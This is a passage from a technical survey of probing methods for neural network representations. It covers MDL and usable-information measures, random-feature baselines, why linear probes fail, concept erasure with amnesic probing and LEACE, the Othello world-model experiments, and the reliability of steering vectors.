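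Code length therefore largely removes the need to tune the probe's size by hand, but it doesn't settle which ELMo layer is better. The real labels have a shorter code at layer 1, whereas selectivity is higher at layer 2. If we subtract the code length for the real labels from the code length for the random ones, as selectivity does with accuracy, the difference is 419 kilobits at layer 1 and 602 at layer 2, which again favors layer 2. Subtracting makes sense if we want to discount layers from which words are easy to identify.

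The two codes can also rank networks differently. Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the online code at layer 2 was shorter with the trained network (55 kilobits against 65), but the variational code was slightly shorter with the random one (54.3 against 56.8). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses these methods, cites earlier evidence that online codes give tighter estimates.

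A short code doesn't rule out confounds either. If nearly all recent songs are electronic, "electronic means recent" is a simple rule that a probe can learn from few examples.

### Information for a particular reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to whoever has to use it. One example is encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By the usual definition, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

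To calculate usable information, we first choose a family V of permitted prediction functions, such as all linear classifiers. H_V(z | x) is the lowest average loss that any member of V can achieve when it sees x, and H_V(z) is the lowest without x. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, the loss is the squared error plus a constant. The difference is the variance of z minus the probe's mean squared error, which equals R squared times the variance of z. The R squared of a linear probe is therefore an exact measure of the information that linear regression can use, not just a poor estimate of mutual information. When seven days lie on a circle, mutual information is at its maximum because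 x identifies the day perfectly, but a linear regression for the day's number gets only 66 percent of the maximum.

Usable information can increase from layer to layer, because the data processing inequality doesn't apply to it. Decrypting a message creates usable information, and so does a layer that replaces the coordinates of a ring of songs with their distances from the centre. Usable information formalises Alain and Bengio's 2016 proposal to define information by what a linear classifier can do. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) call the earlier conclusion about BERT unintuitive. They also propose a measure of information for an agent with limited knowledge and data, and processing can add to this information.

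The same framework offers another way to deal with word identity. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline, such as the word's fixed vector, and another on the baseline together with the representation. The difference between their scores measures what the representation adds. Comparing a probe on the baseline alone with a probe on the representation alone can miss this. If the baseline and the representation each contain a different half of the answer, those two probes score the same, although a probe trained on both would do much better.

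Usable information makes clear what a score means once V is fixed, but not which V to choose. For a monitor with a small compute budget, V should contain whatever probes fit that budget. If we want to know what the next layer could use, V should match what that layer computes. So people disagree about how powerful probes should be partly because they have different purposes. None of these measures shows by itself that the network learned to make the concept readable, because an untrained network can contain usable information too.

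### Random features can be read linearly

Alain and Bengio observed that digits became easier to classify across the layers of an untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues use a known result about random features to explain why linear probes can do well on untrained networks.

Suppose that each activation is a random function of the input, such as the cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the pixels. Any sufficiently smooth concept can be written as a weighted average over infinitely many functions of this kind. A layer has only a sample of them, but the average over a large sample is close to the full average, just as a large poll comes close to the views of the whole population. A probe can supply the weights. To get a mean squared error of at most ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

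d ≥ kK²B² / (εδ)

activations. Here k is the number of concept values to predict, K limits the size of each activation, and B measures how irregularly the concepts vary with the input. Twice as many activations halve the error that the formula guarantees. Nothing in it depends on training.

A real layer may still be too narrow. For a concept such as a song's release date, which depends very irregularly on the letters of the title, B could be so large that the formula would require far more activations than any network has. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much random features explain.

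Kutluozen and colleagues varied the width of the network from 4 to 1,024 units in the simulation from the previous section, where the concept values were pairs of numbers. With random weights, the probe's R squared approached 1 at about 100 units. Beyond that width, the probe scored about the same on an untrained network as on one trained to output the two numbers. The position of a point in a square is an easy concept, so this is close to the best case for random features.

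### Three tests of the representation

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests, which compare a representation with an ideal they call a linear world model, where x is a linear function of the chosen concept values plus a small remainder. This requires much more than an encoding direction for each concept, because the concepts must also account for most of the variation in x.

One test uses the reversed regression from the previous section to measure how much of the variance in x the concepts explain, with R squared calculated over all the activations together. Suppose x has 100 activations with equal variance, where two each hold one concept and the other 98 hold unrelated things. A probe reads both concepts perfectly, but they explain only 2 percent of the variance in x. The maximum R squared depends on the representation, because r concept values can explain at most the variance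 in its r largest principal components. Dividing by this maximum makes different networks easier to compare.

Another test checks whether the variance explained by the concepts lies in the largest principal components. It takes as many of these components as there are concept values, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of their variance the concepts linearly predict. A value near 1 means that the main directions of the representation are linear functions of the concepts.

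The last test is to train a probe under one condition and apply it under another, such as pictures of similar scenes in a different visual style. A probe that relies on features specific to the first style should fail on the second.

In the simulation, the share of x explained separated the networks most clearly. At 1,024 units, it was 99 percent for the network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78 percent for the one trained without the penalty, and 20 percent for the untrained one. The penalty probably matters because reading a faint direction takes large weights, so training favors a stronger direction. The spectral test separated the networks less well at large widths, where even the untrained network reached 0.71.

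### A trained image network

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, an image network trained on unlabelled pictures. They generated 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one set in the American West. Each scene contained four people and two animals, and the concept values were the 12 coordinates of their positions. The probes used ridge regression on 768 activations. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to a copy of DINOv3 with random weights.

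| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding, R squared | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Decoding, R squared, with a tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Share of x explained | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the 12 largest components explained | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true positions, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first four rows use the network's summary vector for the whole image, and the last two use the average of its vectors for small patches of the image.

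Training made the positions easier to read, so random features alone don't explain the score of 0.88. But the size of the gap between the trained and untrained scores depends on how we fit the probe. The untrained features vary much less, so a fixed ridge penalty restrains their probe more strongly. Tuning the penalty doubled the untrained score and cut the gap from 0.55 to 0.25. Using the same penalty for both probes can therefore exaggerate the effect of training. Training helped most with small objects. With the fixed penalty, R squared for the animals was 0.87 with training and 0.17 without, and for the people it was 0.89 and 0.41.

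The positions explained about nine times as large a share of x in the trained network as in the untrained copy, but still far less than the ideal. For the underwater scenes, they explained 35 percent of the most that any 12 values could have explained, compared with 5 percent in the untrained copy. An image network might represent many things besides position, and its training doesn't require position to take up most of x. Probes decoded the positions more accurately from larger versions of DINOv3, with R squared rising from 0.86 to 0.91, while the share of x that the positions explained fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

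When the style changed, the correlation fell by about the same amount in both networks, so the advantage of training stayed about the same. Kutluozen and colleagues take this as the strongest sign that DINOv3 learned directions for position that don't depend on style. But the transfer was only partial. Correlation doesn't measure errors of scale, and even after they rescaled the probe's output to suit the new style, R squared was only 0.16 when transferring one way between styles and 0.31 the other. The result also varied between networks. CLIP transferred hardly better than its untrained copy, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.31, and an untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained one, at 0.46 against 0.27.

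### When the tests mislead

Concepts can explain a large share of the variation in a network's representations even if the network has learned nothing. On dSprites, a collection of images of simple shapes, the concepts explained 61 percent of the variation in an untrained DINOv3 and 9 percent in the trained one, although they could be decoded better from the trained network. In 3D Shapes, which shows a single object in each picture, they explained 84 percent of the variation in the raw pixels. Simple properties such as position and colour account for most of the differences between such pictures, so they also explain much of the variation in a network that hardly changes its input.

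The share also depends on how researchers write down the concepts. They can write an angle as one number or as a sine and a cosine, and they can include a category or leave it out. In two of six comparisons between trained and untrained networks, changing these choices reversed which network had the larger share.

A low share of explained variance rules out a linear world model of the chosen concepts, but not other ways of encoding them. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a faithfully encoded concept scores low if its encoding is curved. In the example with seven days on a circle, the representation encodes only the day, yet a linear regression on the day's number explains only a third of the representation's variance. Concepts in superposition can also score low, because each may have a direction that encodes it well and still account for a tiny part of the variance in x. We should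 therefore expect almost any single concept in a language model to explain only a small share of the variance.

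## What does it mean when a linear probe fails?

When a linear probe does no better than guessing, the concept may be missing from the representation. But it may also be at another layer or token, in a direction the penalty suppresses, or in a form that no weighted sum can read, and sometimes there is too little data to tell. Changing the experiment helps to distinguish these explanations:

| Reason for the failure | What to change | Result if this is the reason |
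|---|---|---|
| The concept is at another layer or token | Fit probes in other places | One of them also scores well on fresh data |
| Too little data | Add training and test examples | The score rises, or becomes clearly different from chance |
| The penalty hides a faint direction | Lower λ or rescale the activations | The score rises |
| The encoding is nonlinear | Fit a nonlinear probe, with random labels as a control | It beats both the linear probe and the control |
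| The concept is absent | All of the above | Nothing helps |

A failed probe is good evidence that a network doesn't encode a concept only if a thorough search has ruled out other explanations for the failure. But a wide search also produces false positives. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits a separate probe at every layer and at several token positions to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. With 32 layers and five positions, that would be 160 probes, and about eight would pass a test at the 5 percent level by chance even if none detected a real signal.

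### Too little data

If x contains nothing about the concept, a probe's AUC on 100 test examples, half in each class, averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058 from chance alone. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use this spread to work out which signals an experiment could detect. For an 80 percent chance of passing a significance test at the 5 percent level, the probe's true AUC has to be about 0.64 with 100 test examples, or 0.55 with 1,000. Cross-validation made the spread up to 31 percent wider in their checks, so the AUC actually needed is somewhat higher.

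Hai and Li wanted to know whether language models encode a person's gender, race, religion or age. On pairs of sentences that differed only in a word such as "man" or "woman", probes on six models had an AUC of about 1. But most ordinary sentences contain no such word. Suppose that a share α of the sentences do, that the probe reads those perfectly, and that it places the others midway between the two groups. It then orders a pair correctly if at least one of the two sentences contains such a word, and otherwise it has to guess. Its AUC is

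0.5 + α(2 − α)/2

With α = 0.1, this is 0.595. An experiment with 100 test sentences would probably miss it, and it would take about 230 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A nonlinear probe wouldn't help, because the other sentences don't contain the answer.

### A direction that the penalty hides

Suppose one neuron has the value 0.05 when z = 1 and −0.05 when z = −1, so it identifies the concept perfectly. Another 50 neurons are unrelated to the concept and have a standard deviation of 1. We fit a ridge regression on 1,000 examples with λ = 100.

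The useful neuron's squared activations add up to 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5, so it keeps only 2.5/102.5 of its weight, or about 2 percent. The other neurons get small weights from chance correlations with the labels and keep about 91 percent of those weights. Together they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the prediction, while the concept moves the prediction by only 0.02 in either direction. The AUC on new data is about 0.57.

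Rescaling every neuron to a standard deviation of 1 brings the AUC back to 1. But rescaling doesn't help if the concept lies in a tiny difference between two neurons that otherwise rise and fall together, since each of them already varies a lot. Trying a wide range of λ, including very small values, is a safer check.

### Four points that no line can separate

Suppose that every singer and every studio in a collection of songs is either British or American. One neuron gives the singer's nationality and another the studio's location. The concept is whether the singer recorded the song abroad:

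| Singer | Studio | x₁ | x₂ | Recorded abroad (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| British | British | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| British | American | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| American | British | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This is the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A linear classifier would need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 for the songs recorded at home, and w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for those recorded abroad. Adding the two conditions for each class gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which can't both be true.

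A line can classify at most three of the four points correctly. If the four kinds of song are equally common, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is zero. Least squares also gives both neurons a weight of zero, and R squared is 0. More data or a smaller penalty would not change this. But x determines z completely, because z = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

The next layer could make the concept linear with two neurons that replace negative sums with zero:

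z = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that two features can each be linearly separable while their combination is not. A linear probe for the combination would fail at that layer but might succeed one layer later, if the network computes the combination in between. That computation needs fairly clean readings of the two features.

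### Checking with a nonlinear probe

If nobody knows the formula, researchers can use a small neural network as the probe. Such a probe may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the model, so it needs a control like Hewitt and Liang's random labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a nonlinear probe on a task about the colours of objects. In all six models tested, the correct answer was among the probe's ten best guesses 82 to 88 percent of the time. With shuffled labels, the figure was 88 to 99 percent, perhaps because ten guesses cover most common colours. Of 72 combinations of model and task, only five had an answer that the nonlinear probe recovered and two simpler readouts missed.

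A nonlinear probe also has to be compared with a fitted linear probe. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) instead compares a small trained network with the model's own output weights, applied directly to an earlier layer. The trained network could do better just because the earlier layer encodes the concept linearly in a different direction from the output weights.

Results can be mixed even for closely related concepts. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, probes predicted whether most of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B would be correct. When the model reasoned at length, a nonlinear probe achieved an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a linear probe. But when the target was the share of correct answers, long reasoning hurt the nonlinear probes more than the linear ones.

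A nonlinear probe can also fail to improve on a linear one when the encoding is curved. Hai and Li simulated concepts on the surface of a sphere, where a linear probe measures the straight-line distance between two classes instead of the longer distance along the surface. With noise in every dimension, both nonlinear probes and a method given the exact shape of the sphere recovered almost none of the difference between the two distances.

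### Linear representation and linear accessibility

A linear probe can also fail on a concept that has its own encoding direction. Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that x is a weighted sum of feature directions:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector wᵢ for which wᵢ·x is close to zᵢ. If we substitute the sum for x, the reading becomes

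wᵢ·x = zᵢ(wᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(wᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j

The last part is interference. If the features' directions are linearly independent, the right probe vectors remove it completely, as in the "cat" and "happy" example. With more features than dimensions, probe vectors can't remove it for every feature, so accurate readings depend on few features being active at a time. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature, and nonlinear otherwise.

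### How many dimensions does linear reading need?

Suppose that at most k of the m features are active in any input. If we allow nonlinear recovery, a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct signals from few measurements, says that a number of dimensions proportional to

k log(m/k)

is enough. The method looks for the combination of features that adds up to x with the smallest total strength. For linear reading with a fixed error tolerance ε, Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions has to be at least proportional to

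(k²/log k) × log(m/k)

and that k² log m is enough, again up to a constant. The requirement is therefore roughly quadratic in k instead of linear.

The square comes from the worst case, in which all k active features shift a reading in the same direction. To keep the total error below ε, each feature can contribute only about ε/k. With random directions in d dimensions, the largest interference between any two of m features is roughly √(log m / d), so d has to be about (k/ε)² log m.

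Choosing the directions more cleverly doesn't help much. The table of all the products wᵢ·aⱼ should have values near 1 on its diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. Its rank is at most d, and Noga Alon proved that such a table must have some large entries off the diagonal if its rank is low. Garg and colleagues use this to show that, when d is too small, at least one probe has 2k features that each interfere by more than ε/k. At least k of those interfere with the same sign, so an input that activates them gives a wrong reading.

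Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) put numbers into these formulas in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, linear reading needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear recovery about 920. A typical language model has 4,096, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear reading. The estimates are rough because they set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. In simulations with up to 200 concepts, nonlinear recovery needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, which would raise the 920 to about 1,840.

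The quadratic requirement also covers every combination of active features, including the least favourable. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that for one fixed set of active features with random directions, a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough to read all the features correctly with high probability.

A single probe is even more likely to work. If 100 features of strength 1 are active along random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the interference in the probe's reading has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5 is 3.2 standard deviations from the expected reading, so the probe is wrong on about 7 inputs in 10,000. Its accuracy on a balanced dataset would be almost perfect. But if 100 out of a million features are active on each input, the average feature is active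 on only one input in 10,000, so the probe would raise about seven false alarms for every correct detection.

A lack of dimensions is therefore a poor explanation for a probe that scores near chance on balanced data, unless the features' directions are far from random. It is more likely to cause errors on rare concepts and unusual combinations.

### A perfect probe that fails on new combinations

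Barin-Pacela and colleagues show how this can happen with three concepts in two dimensions. At most two are active at once, each with a strength between 0 and 1. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The probe has to detect whether z₁ is above 0.5. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, we can write them as

a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

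The probe vector w = (0.5, 0.29) gives w·a₁ = 1, w·a₂ = 0 and w·a₃ = −0.5. When concepts 1 and 2 are active, the probe's output is exactly z₁. When concepts 2 and 3 are active, its output is never above 0, which is below the threshold. The probe makes no errors on these two combinations. But when concepts 1 and 3 are active, its output is z₁ − 0.5z₃, so it misses half the cases in which z₁ is above 0.5, and its accuracy on this combination is 75 percent.

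The representation still contains the answer. Every point on the plane lies between two of the three directions, so we can tell from its position which concepts are active and then solve for their strengths. When concepts 1 and 3 are active, the vector (0.5, −0.29) gives z₁ exactly, but no single vector works for both combinations. Unlike with an ordinary confound, balancing the training set wouldn't make a perfect linear probe possible.

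Barin-Pacela and colleagues also ran larger simulations with random directions. In training, whenever the first concept was active, the other active concepts came from one half of the list, while in the test they came from the other half. With 100 concepts, 10 active and 47 dimensions, the linear probe was 68 percent accurate on the new combinations. Sparse coding, which learns the directions from unlabelled data and then searches for the few concepts that add up to each x, reached 88 percent. Some of the linear probe's errors may come from its threshold, because the first concept was active in every test example but not in every training example.

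The search reached about 97 percent with up to 10,000 concepts when it was given the true directions. But with thousands of concepts, the directions became too hard to learn, and sparse coding did worse than the linear probe.

Linear probes and sparse coding performed almost equally well on real language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested both on eight text classification tasks, such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography. The linear probe averaged 95.62 percent on Gemma-2-2B and sparse coding averaged 95.79 percent. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, they averaged 92.21 and 92.38 percent. These tests did not hold out any combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark does so for natural text, so they don't show that linear probes on real activations fail on new combinations. The near tie suggests that linear probes lose little on tasks like these.

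### What the next layer can read

One could say that a concept a linear probe can't read matters little because, as Elhage and colleagues argued, a neuron in the next layer can't read it in a single step either. Garg and colleagues prove that adding an offset and applying a function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero doesn't avoid the quadratic requirement, because such a function never reverses the order of two readings.

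This is true of a single neuron, but a layer contains thousands of neurons and adds up their outputs. Two neurons were enough to compute the exclusive-or of singer and studio. The feedforward part of one transformer layer can therefore act on a concept that no linear probe can find in its input.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make a broader version of the reply in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. Transformers pass much of their information through linear operations, including the one that turns the last representation into scores for the next token. Any feature that the network reads through such an operation must occupy a fixed set of directions. But their theorem applies only to features that a linear operation can recover, so it doesn't rule out that the network uses others.

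In their own experiment, they trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and replaced its linear output layer with a small neural network. The model was right about 95 percent of the time, but a linear probe on the same representation was right only about 20 percent of the time. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in circles, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

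Ordinary transformers have a linear output layer, but it constrains the representations in the middle of the network less than those at the end. Attention multiplies parts of two tokens' representations to determine how much one token should draw on the other. Saurez and colleagues accept that features used for this may not follow their rule. Vompa also notes that transformers can in principle recover features through repeated nonlinear steps across several layers, but calls the connection to real language models speculative.

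## Does the network use what the probe finds?

A probe's score can't show whether the network uses a concept, because fitting the probe doesn't involve the network's output. Researchers also have to study the output, usually by changing x and seeing how it affects the output.

### Readable but useless

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data that made a property useless for their task, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless, they built what they call a control dataset, keeping only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

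The probe then classified new sentences as past or present tense. For a network that averages its vectors over the words of a sentence, the probe's accuracy was 82.8 percent when the network had been trained on the control dataset and 82.9 percent after ordinary training. Guessing gives 50 percent. Results were similar for classifying the subject or object as singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already encoded it from training on a different task. When the same type of network started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82 to 61 percent. But even with random starting vectors, the probe was about as accurate on a network trained on the control dataset as on one trained on ordinary pairs.

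Training doesn't generally reward a network for deleting information it doesn't need. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings in a task that only required the network to compare the first letters of two strings. The probe detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller representations solved the task equally well but kept less of this information.

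These probes had a hidden layer, so a linear probe might have given lower scores. A high score can still be some evidence of use. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which a model's predictions agreed more with a property when that property took fewer bits to extract.

### Removing what the probe reads

If a network uses a concept, deleting the concept from x should make its output worse. The simplest way to delete what a probe reads is to project x onto the flat surface at right angles to w:

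x′ = x − [(w·x) / (w·w)] w

Afterwards w·x′ is zero for every input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart, but another probe might. In the six-point example, discriminant analysis gave the vector (4, −3). If we project it out, all six points land on a line along (3, 4). The points with z = 1 are at 2, 1.8 and 4 on that line, and those with z = 0 are at 0.8, 2.2 and −0.6. A threshold of 1.5 still classifies five of the six correctly.

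Iterative nullspace projection therefore repeats the process, fitting a new probe to what is left and projecting out that probe's directions, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to find out which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed each property from the last layer, where the vectors have 768 dimensions, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94 percent because it could see the word it had to predict.

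| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
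| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries quite well, but removing this information from BERT did not harm its performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. They also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, but they tested only six properties, which is too few to detect anything but a very strong correlation.

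Removing part of speech reduced accuracy more for some kinds of words than for others. In a version of the experiment where BERT couldn't see the word, accuracy fell by 74 percentage points for conjunctions but only 9 for nouns. This makes sense, because knowing that a word is a conjunction leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands.

For grammatical relations, the method left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did nearly as much damage. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical relations, so in that case the projections had destroyed other information too.

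### Erasing less

The six points also show how to remove a concept with a single projection. If we project out the mean difference, which lies along (1, 0), only the second neuron is left. Its values are 0, 1 and 2 in both classes, so it can't separate them.

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all the classes have the same mean. For a yes-or-no concept, projecting out the difference between the two class means makes them equal.

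Many transformations make the means equal, and LEACE finds the one that changes the representations least on average. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

x′ = x − (w·(x − x̄)) a

where x̄ is the average representation, w is the least-squares probe vector and a is the mean difference, scaled so that w·a = 1. It measures the concept with the probe vector and subtracts it along the encoding direction, which sets every input to the same value. On the six points, the mean squared change is 2.5, compared with 2.9 if we replace the first neuron with its average. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that a common way of steering a model away from a concept is a special case of LEACE, for activations with equal variances and no correlations.

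When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment, the gentler methods gave very different estimates. Mean projection here removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of the rest. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after each removal, again starting from 94 percent:

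| Property | Iterative projection | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

With iterative projection, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did in two of the three cases, so this method gave no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94 percent. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

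Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer in turn. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, an open language model, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no effect. An older method raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from predicting with token frequencies alone. So estimates of how much a model relies on a concept can depend heavily on how the concept is removed.

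### A board inside a network

Removing the concept can make the output worse, but so can many other kinds of damage. A more specific test is to change the concept to another value and check whether the output changes to match. The best-known example uses Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares such as "E3", and the network was never given the rules or shown a board. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network.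 Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7 percent, compared with about 25 percent on the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted x until the nonlinear probe reported one disc as flipped, and repeated this at each later layer. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked equally well, with an average of 0.06 errors, on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have memorised the right moves for them.

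*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network encodes the board linearly. The earlier linear probes, whose failure had suggested a nonlinear encoding, were trained to predict the wrong concept. They classified each square as "black", "white" or "empty", and their accuracy never exceeded 75 percent. Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6 percent when the squares were labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move.

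*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) gives the reason. The network predicts moves for black and white in turn, and the rules are the same for both, so all that matters is which discs belong to the player to move. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, as in the previous section's example of songs recorded abroad, so a linear probe can't read it even if ownership and turn each have their own direction.

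The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc by adding a multiple of a probe vector to x at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" vector, which gave an average of 0.02 errors.

This is unusually strong evidence because the rules of Othello determine exactly how the output should change. But the network may also have ways of finding legal moves that don't use the encoded board. Late in the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because it used a shortcut when few squares were empty. Changing the encoded board still changed its moves in these positions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out more generally that a successful intervention identifies one way to control a behaviour,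 not the only mechanism behind it.

The board is readable in other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

### Probing and steering the same network

Outside board games, it is harder to say what a network should output after an intervention. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) studied a version of DINOv3 for recognising individual gorillas in camera-trap photographs. Its training rewarded it only for telling individuals apart, but a linear probe could predict a gorilla's sex (AUC 0.91) and whether it was an adult (AUC 0.89) for animals that neither the network nor the probe had seen in training.

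They then added the probe vector for the opposite sex to the representation of each photograph and looked up the five most similar photographs of other gorillas. For 24 percent of the photographs, the best match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Adding a random vector of the same length changed the match in this way for less than 4 percent.

A large enough push can change any output by breaking the representation. Nolting and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each photograph's final vector to its nearest neighbour, and counted the representation as broken if that distance exceeded the distance for 99 percent of normal photographs. At the strength that gave the 24 percent, fewer than 1 percent of representations were broken. For age, the matches changed substantially only at strengths that also broke many representations, although the age probe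 had scored almost as well as the sex probe.

The result for sex is good evidence that the direction affects which gorillas the network treats as similar. It doesn't show that sex determines which individual the network recognises, because Nolting and colleagues had to exclude photographs of the same gorilla from the comparison. Those photographs were so similar that steering would have been impossible with them included.

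Interventions may be more likely to succeed when the probe scores higher. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports experiments on three language models that removed a direction linked to the model giving in and changing its answer. Removal had no effect on behaviour in the two models where the probe scored 0.632 and 0.710, although even the lower score was clearly better than chance. In the third, where the probe scored 0.778, the model changed its answer 4.8 percentage points less often. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the results show that a probe can detect a concept significantly better than chance along a direction whose removal doesn't change the behaviour.

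A single accurate probe can combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split representations into features, then ranked the features by how much the probe relied on them and by how strongly the model's output responded to them. Removing features that ranked high on both changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

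Probes are also a poor guide to where in a network a concept has the most effect. *LEACE* found that erasing part of speech from BERT did the most damage at layer 11, although probes for it were most accurate at earlier layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. A probe along one direction worked from the input through layer 15, but intervening along that direction had by far its largest effect at layer 5.

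### When steering is unreliable

Steering often works on average but fails on individual inputs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors as mean differences, using seven kinds of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often reversed. Vectors from different kinds of prompt often pointed in different directions, but none was clearly better.

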